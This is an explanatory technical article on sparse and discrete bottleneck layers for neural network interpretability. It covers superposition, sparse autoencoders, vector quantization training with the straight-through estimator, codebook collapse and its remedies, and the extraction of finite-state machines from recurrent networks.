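# Sparse and discrete bottleneck layers for making neural network representations inspectable

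## What is a sparse or discrete bottleneck, and what is it meant to make visible?

A bottleneck is a layer of a neural network that restricts what can pass from one part of the network to the next. A sparse bottleneck allows only a few of its units to be non-zero for any one input, while a discrete bottleneck limits its output to entries from a finite list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, build these layers into networks so that people can inspect their internal representations.

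The internal representations of an ordinary neural network are hard to interpret. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) contrasts them with conventional software, where programmers keep separate concerns in separate parts of the code and a setting is either on or off. In a network, many pieces of information share one dense list of real numbers, and nothing in the list is ever completely off.

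### Layers, activation vectors and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list that a layer produces for one input position is its activation vector, or hidden state. A vector with 1,024 entries is a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and researchers speak of directions in that space.

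Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from the residual stream at one token to the residual stream at another. The MLP block works on each token separately. It reads the stream, computes a wide layer of neurons and adds the result back. If r is the stream before the layer, a the attention output and m the MLP output, the stream after the layer is r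 + a + m.

A single MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to this sum (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Only the activation changes from token to token.

The residual stream has limited room for the information written to it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. The individual dimensions also have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives a reason to hope that each neuron might represent something.

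### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as the neurons in image models that respond to curves at a particular angle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) thought such neurons were rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that fire for clusters as different as poetry and dice.

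The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a month" or "this text is French". Suppose a layer stores three features in a vector with two entries, using directions that form an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

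Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The activation vector is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the features are recovered exactly. If the first two features occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are recovered at half strength. If all three occur together, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and none is recovered. The scheme therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. The two entries of the activation vector are also hard to interpret, because the first is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, and the second has opposite signs for the second and third features.

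Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Their toy network compressed a vector x to a shorter vector Wx and rebuilt it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without the ReLU, it kept only as many features as Wx had dimensions. With the ReLU, and when each feature was absent from most inputs, it stored extra features in directions that were not all perpendicular. For example, it arranged five equally important features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon.

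Polysemanticity is an observed property of a neuron, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer could store just two features in two neurons, along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both features.

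How much superposition explains about real language models became openly disputed in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that had supplied much of the original evidence, and that most of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses grow out of one another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and concedes that the estimate depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing.

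In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured something narrower, which was how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still fire in unrelated contexts. One of their example neurons promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer.

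The number of active neurons is a separate difficulty. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They still found some polysemantic neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the absolute number rose about twentyfold. So ordinary neurons look more readable than they did in 2022, but a reader of a large model still has a great many to follow at every token, and a bottleneck lets the designer set that number.

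### Sparse, discrete and combined bottlenecks

The simplest sparse bottleneck keeps the k strongest units of a layer and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this inside every MLP block of a small language model. The paper's main model has 8,192 neurons per block and a k of eight. At each position, the block computes all the activations, keeps the eight largest and sets the rest to exactly zero. Its output is the sum of eight fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activation of its neuron. The surviving neurons keep their activation values, so whether a neuron fires at 0.3 or 4.1 affects what the later layers receive.

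A discrete bottleneck replaces graded activations with a finite set of possible states. In vector quantization (VQ), the layer has a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors called codes. The layer compares its activation vector with every code and passes on the closest one instead, much as rounding replaces 3.2 with 3. As the Stanford AI Lab describes it, the codebook "specifies all the states a network's layer can be in". Limiting each unit to a few fixed values, or levels, also makes the set of states finite. Ten units with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible joint states.

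Tamkin and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their layer has a codebook of C codes and computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector and each code, which depends on the angle between the two vectors but not their lengths. It selects the k most similar codes and outputs their unweighted sum. Later layers receive nothing else about the original activation vector, so they cannot recover its length or tell whether the last code selected was only slightly more similar to it than the next one. The selection step complicates gradient-based training, which needs a special rule to pass gradients through it.

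Sparse coding, which rebuilds a signal from a few elements of a large dictionary, was an established subject in neuroscience and signal processing by the 1990s. Olshausen and Field used it in 1997 to model the visual cortex. Vector quantization is also an older technique, from data compression. The VQ-VAE brought it into modern neural networks in 2017 by quantizing the hidden state of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

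### Native and post-hoc features

One can also leave the network as it is and fit a sparse description to it afterwards. Elhage and colleagues described both approaches in 2022, along with mixtures of the two. They expected a model without superposition to perform worse, and a description fitted afterwards to be hard to find.

The usual tool for the second route is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network fitted to a finished model's activations. The SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) takes an activation vector x and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M has more rows than x has entries, then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Mᵀc. Each row of M is a feature direction, and each entry of c is the strength of one feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error,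 and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every row of M, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the rows longer. A transcoder is similar in design but predicts a block's output from the block's input.

Features of this sort are post-hoc because they are fitted to a frozen model that never used them in its computation. Native features are units that the model computes with, such as its MLP neurons, the eight surviving neurons of a sparse block or the codes in a codebook layer.

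Post-hoc features leave a remainder, the difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 425,984 features in total, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons. Keeping the model's outputs unchanged with the SAEs inserted still required adding the remainder back and holding it fixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give such uninterpretable error terms as one reason for returning to neurons.

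A small remainder does not guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because they knew their model's true units. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one sparse MLP block, gave both the correct dictionary size and the correct k, and found the learned direction closest to each neuron's true output vector. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The best of 8,192 random directions in a space of that size would reach about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but did not closely match the units the model was using. The test covers a single layer of a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and nobody can run it on an ordinary large model, where the true features are unknown.

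Native features avoid this problem, but building them in produces a different model. Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a pretrained model and then train the whole model further, and they acknowledge that anyone who reads the codes is interpreting a new network, often a slightly weaker one. The codes describe that network's states exactly, while an SAE gives only an approximate account of the model that people actually use.

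### How much can pass

A codebook layer limits how much information can pass through it. If the layer picks k different codes out of C, in no particular order, it has "C choose k" possible outputs, so it can transmit at most log₂(C choose k) bits, rounded up to a whole number, each time it runs.

With one code from 10,000 the sum is short: log₂ 10,000 is 13.3, which rounds up to 14. Eight choices in order would come to 8 × 13.3, or about 106 bits. But addition ignores order, and eight codes can stand in 8! = 40,320 different orders, which takes off 15.3 bits and leaves 91. Tamkin and colleagues give these figures for comparison:

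| What the layer passes on | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

These are upper limits, which a layer would reach only by using every combination equally often. Tamkin and colleagues found that a small story-writing model used a few codes constantly and hardly ever selected most of the others. The limit applies to each codebook separately, and it restricts what a block adds to the residual stream, not what the stream already carries.

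Choosing eight neurons from 8,192 takes about 89 bits, close to the figure for eight codes. If the layer also stores each chosen neuron's strength as a 16-bit number, the eight strengths can carry up to 128 more bits. The strengths could then carry more information than the choice of neurons, and a reader who notes only which neurons fired would miss that information.

A layer can have a finite number of states and still have too many to read. With k = 1 the layer has 10,000 possible outputs, and a patient person or a language model can go through them all. With k = 8 it has about 2⁹¹, or 2.5 × 10²⁷, and a computer listing a billion a second would need nearly 80 billion years. There are still only 10,000 codes, but reading them amounts to reading the layer only if each code means the same thing regardless of which other codes are active with it.

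Nothing in the design ensures that each code has a meaning of its own. Tamkin and colleagues raise the possibility that codes 1 and 2 together might represent happiness while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars, in which case code 1 would mean nothing by itself. They reply that selection by cosine similarity is too simple to make elaborate combinations easy, and that combinations of directions raise the same concern. The first reply is plausible, but it is an argument about what training is likely to produce, not a measurement. The second shows only that interpreting directions is no better in this respect.

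### Features as directions and features as points

Graded and on-off units reflect two different views of what a feature is. SAEs assume that a feature is a direction in activation space and that the distance along it gives the feature's strength. Directions are the natural format for linear operations, which make up much of a network. Word vectors also fit this view, since "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A direction can also represent degree, so a slightly sad sentence and a desperate one can lie at different distances along the same line.

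The distance along a feature's direction is hard to interpret. If a feature for sadness has the value 0.52, the text might be moderately sad, the network might have moderate evidence of strong sadness, or 0.52 might be background noise for this feature. Tamkin and colleagues add that one direction can hold several features. Its positive and negative sides could represent different things, and a later layer could treat low, medium and high values as three separate categories. Faint activations may also carry information that an observer ignores. Some features seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites the position vectors that GPT-2 learns, which form a helix that looks like a circle from one end.

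Codebooks treat a feature as a point. A code is either absent or present at a fixed length, so there are no intermediate values such as 0.52 to interpret, and inactive codes contribute exactly nothing. However, a single code for sadness cannot distinguish a slightly sad sentence from a desperate one. The network can work around this by using separate codes for mild and severe sadness, or by activating more sadness codes in the severe case. Tamkin and colleagues take the good performance of their language models as a sign that such workarounds suffice, which is fair for prediction. But the workarounds make the network harder to inspect, because they either add codes to interpret or make meaning depend on combinations of codes again. A code can also stand for several things at once, as Tamkin and colleagues found in some of their models.

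In the sparse MLP block, inactive neurons are exactly zero, like inactive codes, but active neurons still vary in strength, and someone has to interpret that strength.

### Three promises

One reason to build a bottleneck into a network is to let a person list a layer's states. Given the capacity count, this is literally possible only when the layer uses a single code at a time. For larger k, a person can list the individual codes but not their combinations. Another reason is that each unit is meant to have one meaning, so that a label based on some examples still fits when the unit fires on new text. A list of codes is not much help if the code for months also fires on surnames.

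The last promise concerns interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal unit during a run to test whether behaviour changes as the unit's interpretation predicts. With k = 1, the researcher replaces the active code with another, which leaves the layer in a state it could have reached by itself. Editing along SAE features takes more care. Cunningham and colleagues run the model on two sentences and shift the first sentence's activation vector along each chosen feature by the difference in that feature's strength between the two. The part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct still comes from the first sentence.

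## How can a network be trained through a choice among discrete codes?

After each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For weights in the layers before a codebook, this calculation does not give a useful gradient. Suppose the codebook contains the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the layer before it outputs (0.9, 0.2). The nearest code is (1, 0), so the later layers receive (1, 0). If a small change in the weights moves the output to (0.91, 0.2), the nearest code is still (1, 0), and the loss stays the same. The gradient for the earlier weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the boundary between two codes, where the chosen code changes abruptly, so gradient descent alone cannot train those layers through the codebook.

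### The vector-quantized autoencoder

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the standard solution to this problem, the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An encoder turns the input into one or more vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest code in Euclidean distance, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the codes alone. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, the encoder turned a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid of vectors, and the quantizer replaced each vector with one of 512 codes. Recording which of the 512 codes was chosen takes nine bits, so the codes needed about 43 times less space than the pixels.

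The loss of a variational autoencoder normally includes a penalty for how much the encoder's distribution over codes differs from an assumed prior distribution. In the VQ-VAE, the prior makes all codes equally likely and the encoder selects one code with certainty, so the penalty is constant and doesn't affect training.

The straight-through estimator supplies the missing gradient. On the forward pass, the decoder receives the chosen code. On the backward pass, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoder's input and copies it unchanged to the encoder's output, as if the quantizer were the identity function. Let z be the encoder output, e the chosen code, and sg ("stop gradient") an operation whose contents the program treats as a constant when computing gradients. The layer can then be written in one line of code as z + sg(e − z), which equals e but has a derivative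 of 1 with respect to z.

The derivative with respect to e is zero, so the reconstruction error never reaches the codes. They need a loss of their own, and the full loss is:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

The middle term, the codebook loss, pulls the code towards the encoder output, which is held fixed. The last term, the commitment loss, holds the code fixed and pulls the encoder output towards it. Without the commitment loss, the encoder outputs could keep growing whenever the codes were updated more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results. In a codebook transformer, the next-token prediction loss replaces the reconstruction error.

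### One training step with three codes

With the encoder output z = (0.9, 0.2), the squared distances to the three codes are:

- to (1, 0): 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
- to (0, 1): 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45
- to (−1, 0): 1.9² + 0.2² = 3.65

The layer picks the code (1, 0). The codebook loss is 0.05 and the commitment loss is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, so the two quantization terms add up to 0.0625. Both terms are computed from the same distance, but the codebook loss updates the chosen code while the commitment loss updates the encoder.

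The gradient of the codebook loss with respect to the code is 2(e − z) = (0.2, −0.4). With a learning rate of 0.1, the code moves from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04), a fifth of the way to the encoder output. The gradient of the commitment loss with respect to the encoder output is 0.25 × 2(z − e) = (−0.05, 0.1). Alone, it would move the output to (0.905, 0.19), a twentieth of the way to the code. (In practice the program changes the encoder's weights, and the output moves as a result.)

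The reconstruction error also trains the encoder. Suppose its gradient at the decoder's input is (0.5, −1), so the error would fall if the first number were slightly smaller and the second slightly larger. The straight-through estimator copies this gradient to the encoder output, where it adds to the commitment gradient for a total of (0.45, −0.9). The output moves to (0.855, 0.29), away from the current code and towards (0, 1). If the codes and the decoder's gradient stayed the same, the sixth such step would carry the output across the diagonal, and the layer would start to pick (0, 1) instead. The encoder can therefore learn to choose a different code even though the choice itself has no gradient.

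The other two codes do not move at all in this step, because neither appears in the loss.

A common alternative to the codebook loss is to set each code to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. For each code, the program stores a count N and a vector sum m. If n outputs in the current batch choose the code, the updates are N ← γN + (1 − γ)n and m ← γm + (1 − γ)(sum of those outputs), and the code becomes m/N. Van den Oord and colleagues describe this method in an appendix and recommend γ = 0.99, though they used the codebook loss in their own experiments. With that γ, if N = 1 and m = (1, 0), a single output of (0.9, 0.2) moves the code from (1, 0) to (0.999, 0.002). In *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), Huh, Cheung and colleagues point out that the method amounts to ordinary gradient descent on the codebook loss, with 1 − γ as the learning rate.

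The copied gradient is an approximation, because the program computes it at the code and applies it at the encoder output. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error is at most the distance between the two points times a measure of how sharply the loss curves there. A codebook that fits the encoder outputs closely therefore gives better gradients as well as better reconstructions. But Huh and colleagues warn against taking a small gradient error as a sign that training is going well. When only a few codes remain in use, the encoder can easily learn to output exactly those codes, and the error falls to zero.

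### What the 2017 paper claimed about its codes

The best evidence that VQ-VAE codes mean something came from speech. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model with 128 codes on raw audio, at 25 codes per second, without any text or phoneme labels. They then matched each code with the phoneme that most often accompanied it. This mapping gave the correct one of 41 phonemes 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme. In another experiment, they encoded one person's speech and decoded it with a different speaker's identity, which changed the voice but kept the words the same.

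From this they concluded that the codes were "closely related to phonemes". The results support that, but they don't show that each code was a phoneme. Half of the matches were wrong, and the paper notes that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it. They also did not label codes individually, or swap a single code to test whether the sound changed as its label would predict. Their main aim was a discrete model that generated data about as well as continuous ones, and they nearly achieved it. On small colour images, their model needed 4.67 bits per dimension, against 4.51 for a continuous autoencoder and 5.14 for an earlier discrete method.

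### Sampling a code

The encoder can also output one score per code and draw a code at random, with higher scores making a code more likely. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, contrast this design with nearest-code lookup. A random draw has no gradient either, so the Gumbel-softmax method replaces it with a smooth approximation. It adds random noise gᵢ, from a Gumbel distribution, to each score lᵢ and gives code i the weight

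wᵢ = exp((lᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((lⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The decoder receives the weighted sum of the codes. If the noisy scores are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature τ of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first code a weight above 0.9999. Training usually starts at a high temperature and lowers it. According to van den Oord and colleagues, the gradients are steady but biased at first, and become noisier as the bias disappears.

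At high temperatures, the proportions of the blend can carry information that a list of codes does not show. Van den Oord and colleagues had this problem with a related method that gradually hardens a soft choice. When they trained with it from scratch, the decoder always learned to invert the blend, so there was no real quantization. Anyone reading the codes should therefore use hard choices in the finished network. If that network still samples its codes, the same input can produce different ones on different runs.

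### Keeping the k strongest units

Top-k selection, the rule used in the sparse MLP blocks described earlier, is simpler to train through. The selected activations still vary smoothly, so gradients pass through them as usual, while unselected units receive no gradient.

If the kept units are all set to exactly 1, a reader has no activation strengths to interpret, but the gradient is missing again. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders this way in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They used a hard step from 0 to 1 in the forward pass and the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in the backward pass. With Adam, the most common optimiser, nearly all units of the binary sparse autoencoders stopped activating, so Quirke and colleagues switched to a different optimiser.

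They also found Gumbel-softmax unstable when combined with top-k, and replaced top-k with a rule that splits the units into k equal groups and keeps the strongest unit in each. A reader can treat each group as a variable with a fixed set of values. However, two features in the same group can never be active together, even if they occur together in the data.

### Building a code from parts

A large codebook takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of work to label. Product quantization cuts the vector into pieces and gives each piece its own small codebook. Two codebooks of 256 codes give 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations from 512 stored vectors, so the reader has 512 items to label instead of 65,536. However, the cut follows the order of the vector's entries, so one piece may mean little without the other.

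Residual quantization applies several codebooks in turn to the whole vector. With z = (0.9, 0.2), the first stage selects (1, 0), leaving a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). If the second codebook contains (−0.1, 0.1), adding it brings the sum to (0.9, 0.1) and reduces the squared error from 0.05 to 0.01. Later codes are corrections, and the same correction may mean different things after different first codes. A reader can therefore treat the first code as a coarse summary but can't expect later codes to have labels of their own.

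Scalar quantization rounds each entry of the vector separately. In finite scalar quantization (FSQ), each entry can take only a few fixed levels. With levels −1, 0 and 1, the vector (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). The grid of possible outputs is fixed in advance, so FSQ needs no learned codebook or codebook loss. Lookup-free quantization (LFQ) uses two values per entry, and some recurrent networks use similar units with three levels. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) learn the levels for each entry separately, hoping that each entry will come to represent one property of the input.

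How to interpret a code depends on the design. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that in a plain codebook, each code can represent its own feature, independently of the others. In a grid, neighbouring cells differ in only one entry, so a label for a cell makes sense only if the entries have meanings.

Grids also fit some data badly. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, start from the fact that every scalar grid is a special case of product quantization, which is a special case of vector quantization. The best vector codebook therefore never has a larger error than the best grid with the same number of states. The gap is widest when the data occupy a small part of the space. If all the encoder outputs lie along the diagonal of a square, a vector codebook can place 16 codes along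 that line, but a 4 × 4 grid has only four cells on it.

### Why codes die

Vector codebooks often fall far short of this ideal because training leaves most codes unused. Researchers call this codebook collapse, and they call the codes that the layer never or almost never selects dead codes. In *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026), training was significantly updating only four of a perception system's 1,024 codes by the eleventh pass through the data.

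Utilisation is the share of codes that the layer selects at least once in a test set. It can be high even when the layer uses the codes very unevenly, so many studies also report perplexity, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of inputs assigned to code i. If four codes receive 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the inputs, utilisation is 100% but perplexity is 1.2. Equal use of all four would give a perplexity of 4.

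In the worked example, only the code (1, 0) moved, and it moved closer to the encoder output, which makes the layer more likely to choose it next time. If all the encoder outputs lie near (0.9, 0.2), the other two codes never move. Huh and colleagues observed this in an image classifier whose codebook initially matched the encoder outputs well. After a small number of training steps, more than 95% of the codes received no inputs.

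Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace the problem to the encoder, which keeps changing during training. A code updates only when an input selects it, but every change to the encoder's weights moves the outputs for all inputs. An output can therefore drift out of a code's reach before the code is next updated. They predicted that larger batches would help because more codes would update at each step, and reconstruction did improve steadily with batch size.

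Drift can kill codes that started well, but a poor starting position is enough on its own. *StableVQ* (2026) froze the encoder and trained only the codebook. With the standard loss, utilisation was still stuck at about 12.5% after 5,000 steps. According to the paper, if the codes begin much closer together than the encoder outputs, a few of them take all the inputs for a long time; if they begin much further apart, the codes in the middle take all the inputs and the outer ones are never the nearest to any output.

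Dead codes make a codebook harder to interpret mainly because each surviving code has to cover many different inputs. *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a residual quantizer assigned every item in its catalogue to the same first-stage code. The training loss did not clearly reveal the failure, so anyone who plans to interpret a codebook should check directly how often each code is used.

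### Resets, scaling and codebook size

The simplest remedy is to replace a dead code with a recent encoder output. Huh and colleagues tested this and other remedies in a classifier with 1,024 codes. With random initialisation and no remedy, 6.8% of codes were active and the classifier reached 59.3% accuracy. Replacing every code that had gone unused for 20 training steps raised these figures to 99.9% and 68.6%. Starting the codes at the cluster centres of encoder outputs, found with the k-means algorithm, kept 81.4% of codes active and gave 67.0% accuracy without replacing any. Rerunning k-means on the whole codebook after each pass through the data also kept 99% of codes active, but accuracy suffered because the rest of the network had to adjust to new codes each time.

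The timing and method of resets affect how many codes stay in use. The multilingual study kept all 256 first-stage codes in use by recycling dead ones at every step, while a variant with resets every two passes through the data had only eight codes in use. *Flow-Matching-Based Protein Structure Tokenizer Made Efficient and Easy* (2026) gives each replacement a high starting count so that it isn't classed as dead again before any inputs are assigned to it. *DES-JEPA* (2026), a model of event sequences, replaces dead codes in batches and also penalises uneven use. Naive training used at most 10 of its 768 codes, and the final model reached a perplexity of about 500. A reset can change what a code stands for, so labels are reliable only after the resets have stopped.

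Normalisation can bring more codes into use. If all the encoder outputs share a large common component, they sit in a narrow cone and the same code tends to be closest to all of them. Subtracting the mean raised the number of live first-stage codes in the multilingual study from 1 to 22. Choosing codes by cosine similarity kept all 256 live, but the codes at different stages became highly correlated and many items got identical code sequences. The final version went back to Euclidean distance. Normalisation can also leave codes unused. In *StableVQ*, scaling all vectors to the same length spread the codes over the whole sphere while the encoder outputs stayed in one region of it, and an otherwise strong method used only 18.75% or 62.5% of its codes, depending on how they were initialised.

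A larger initial codebook does not by itself make a network use more codes. On photographs of faces, Fang, Guo and colleagues found that plain vector quantization used about 600 codes whether the codebook had 16,384, 50,000 or 100,000 (3.8%, 1.2% and 0.6%). In Zeng and Shi (2026), *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook*, a tenfold increase from 1,024 codes reduced the number in use from 467 to 280. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) recommends large codebooks because they bring codes closer to the encoder outputs early in training, but only together with a method that keeps the codes in use. Shortening the code vectors helps more reliably. *StableVQ* reports that an image model with 16,384 codes used 97% of them when each code had 8 numbers and 0.29% when each had 256.

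### Which remedies work best now

Recent methods update the whole codebook at once instead of reviving unused codes one by one. One approach passes all the codes through a shared learned function, so an update caused by one code also shifts the others. With a single linear layer, this can reach full usage at about 16,000 codes, but the 2025 study found that usage dropped sharply when the learning rate was lowered towards the end of training. The study's more complex function kept usage at 100% with 262,000 codes. *StableVQ* gets the same result with a linear layer by giving inactive codes the targets of nearby active ones, and it recovers from bad starting positions much faster than earlier methods.

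Another approach adds a loss that makes the distribution of codes resemble the distribution of encoder outputs. Fang, Guo and colleagues use a Wasserstein loss, which matches the mean and covariance of the two distributions. Another version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions without assuming they are Gaussian. On the face photographs, the Wasserstein version used all 100,000 codes, with a perplexity of about 93,000. Zeng and Shi train a small additional network to spread the codes evenly over the regions where encoder outputs occur. They report that every code was used at every codebook size they tried, and that training took about 16% longer in one of their tests.

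The most useful comparison is by Fang, Mou and colleagues, who froze one pretrained image encoder and changed only the quantizer. Each quantizer had 65,536 possible states per position, and the decoder could adapt to the new codes. Reconstruction FID measures how far the statistics of the rebuilt images are from those of the originals, so lower is better.

| Method | Utilisation | Quantization error | Reconstruction FID |
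|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector quantization | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Online clustering | 13.5% | 0.280 | 1.38 |
| Moving averages | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| Wasserstein matching | 99.6% | 0.201 | 0.92 |
| MMD matching | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| Product quantization with moving averages | 100% | 0.209 | 0.93 |
| FSQ | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| LFQ | 29.8% | 0.279 | 1.30 |

Distribution matching performs best, although Fang is also the lead author of the paper on the Wasserstein method. FSQ uses every cell of its grid but reconstructs images less well than moving averages, which leave a third of the codes unused. Across the methods tested, quantization error predicted reconstruction quality almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996), while utilisation predicted it much less well (−0.54). A fixed grid does not guarantee full use. In Zeng and Shi's experiments, LFQ used 0.8% of 16,384 cells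 without an extra loss that rewards even usage, and 100% with it.

The share of codes in use also depends heavily on the setting. Moving averages kept 65.5% of the codes in use in the table, 14% of 16,384 codes on the face photographs, and all of the codes in the smaller codebooks that Lu and colleagues tested. FSQ is the easiest way to get full usage without tuning, but a matched codebook is better where accuracy matters. These comparisons score images rather than explanations, so they don't show which codes are easier to read.

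Lu and colleagues question whether quantization is needed during training. A VQ-VAE moves its codes towards a k-means solution, so one could instead train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it and run k-means on its activation vectors, with less computation. They suspect that quantizing during training helps the encoder learn better representations, but they know of no study that has tested this.

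## Can the memory of a recurrent network be turned into a finite-state machine?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its only memory of earlier items is the hidden state it passes from each step to the next. If a bottleneck limits both the hidden state and the inputs to a finite set of values, the network becomes a finite-state machine, or automaton. One can draw the machine as a diagram with a circle for each state and an arrow for each input.

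In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to read zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. A finite-state machine can do this with two states, switching to the other state at each 1 and staying where it is at each 0. But their network had 100 real-valued units, and nobody could tell from the units' values that it was following this rule.

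### Clustering, queries and the proxy problem

Researchers were already studying the resemblance between recurrent networks and automata in the late 1980s, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026). Methods for extracting automata from trained networks appeared by the early 1990s in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) and *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992). The seven Tomita grammars, a common benchmark still in use, are rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones, such as "no three zeros in a row".

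*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual procedure for extracting a finite-state machine. The researcher runs the network on many strings, collects the hidden state at every step and groups similar hidden states together. Each group becomes a state of the machine, and the observed moves between groups become its transitions. Giles and colleagues formed the groups with a grid, cutting the range of each hidden unit into intervals. With two intervals per unit, the grid has 1,024 cells for 10 units and more than four billion for 32. Clustering methods such as k-means avoid this growth.

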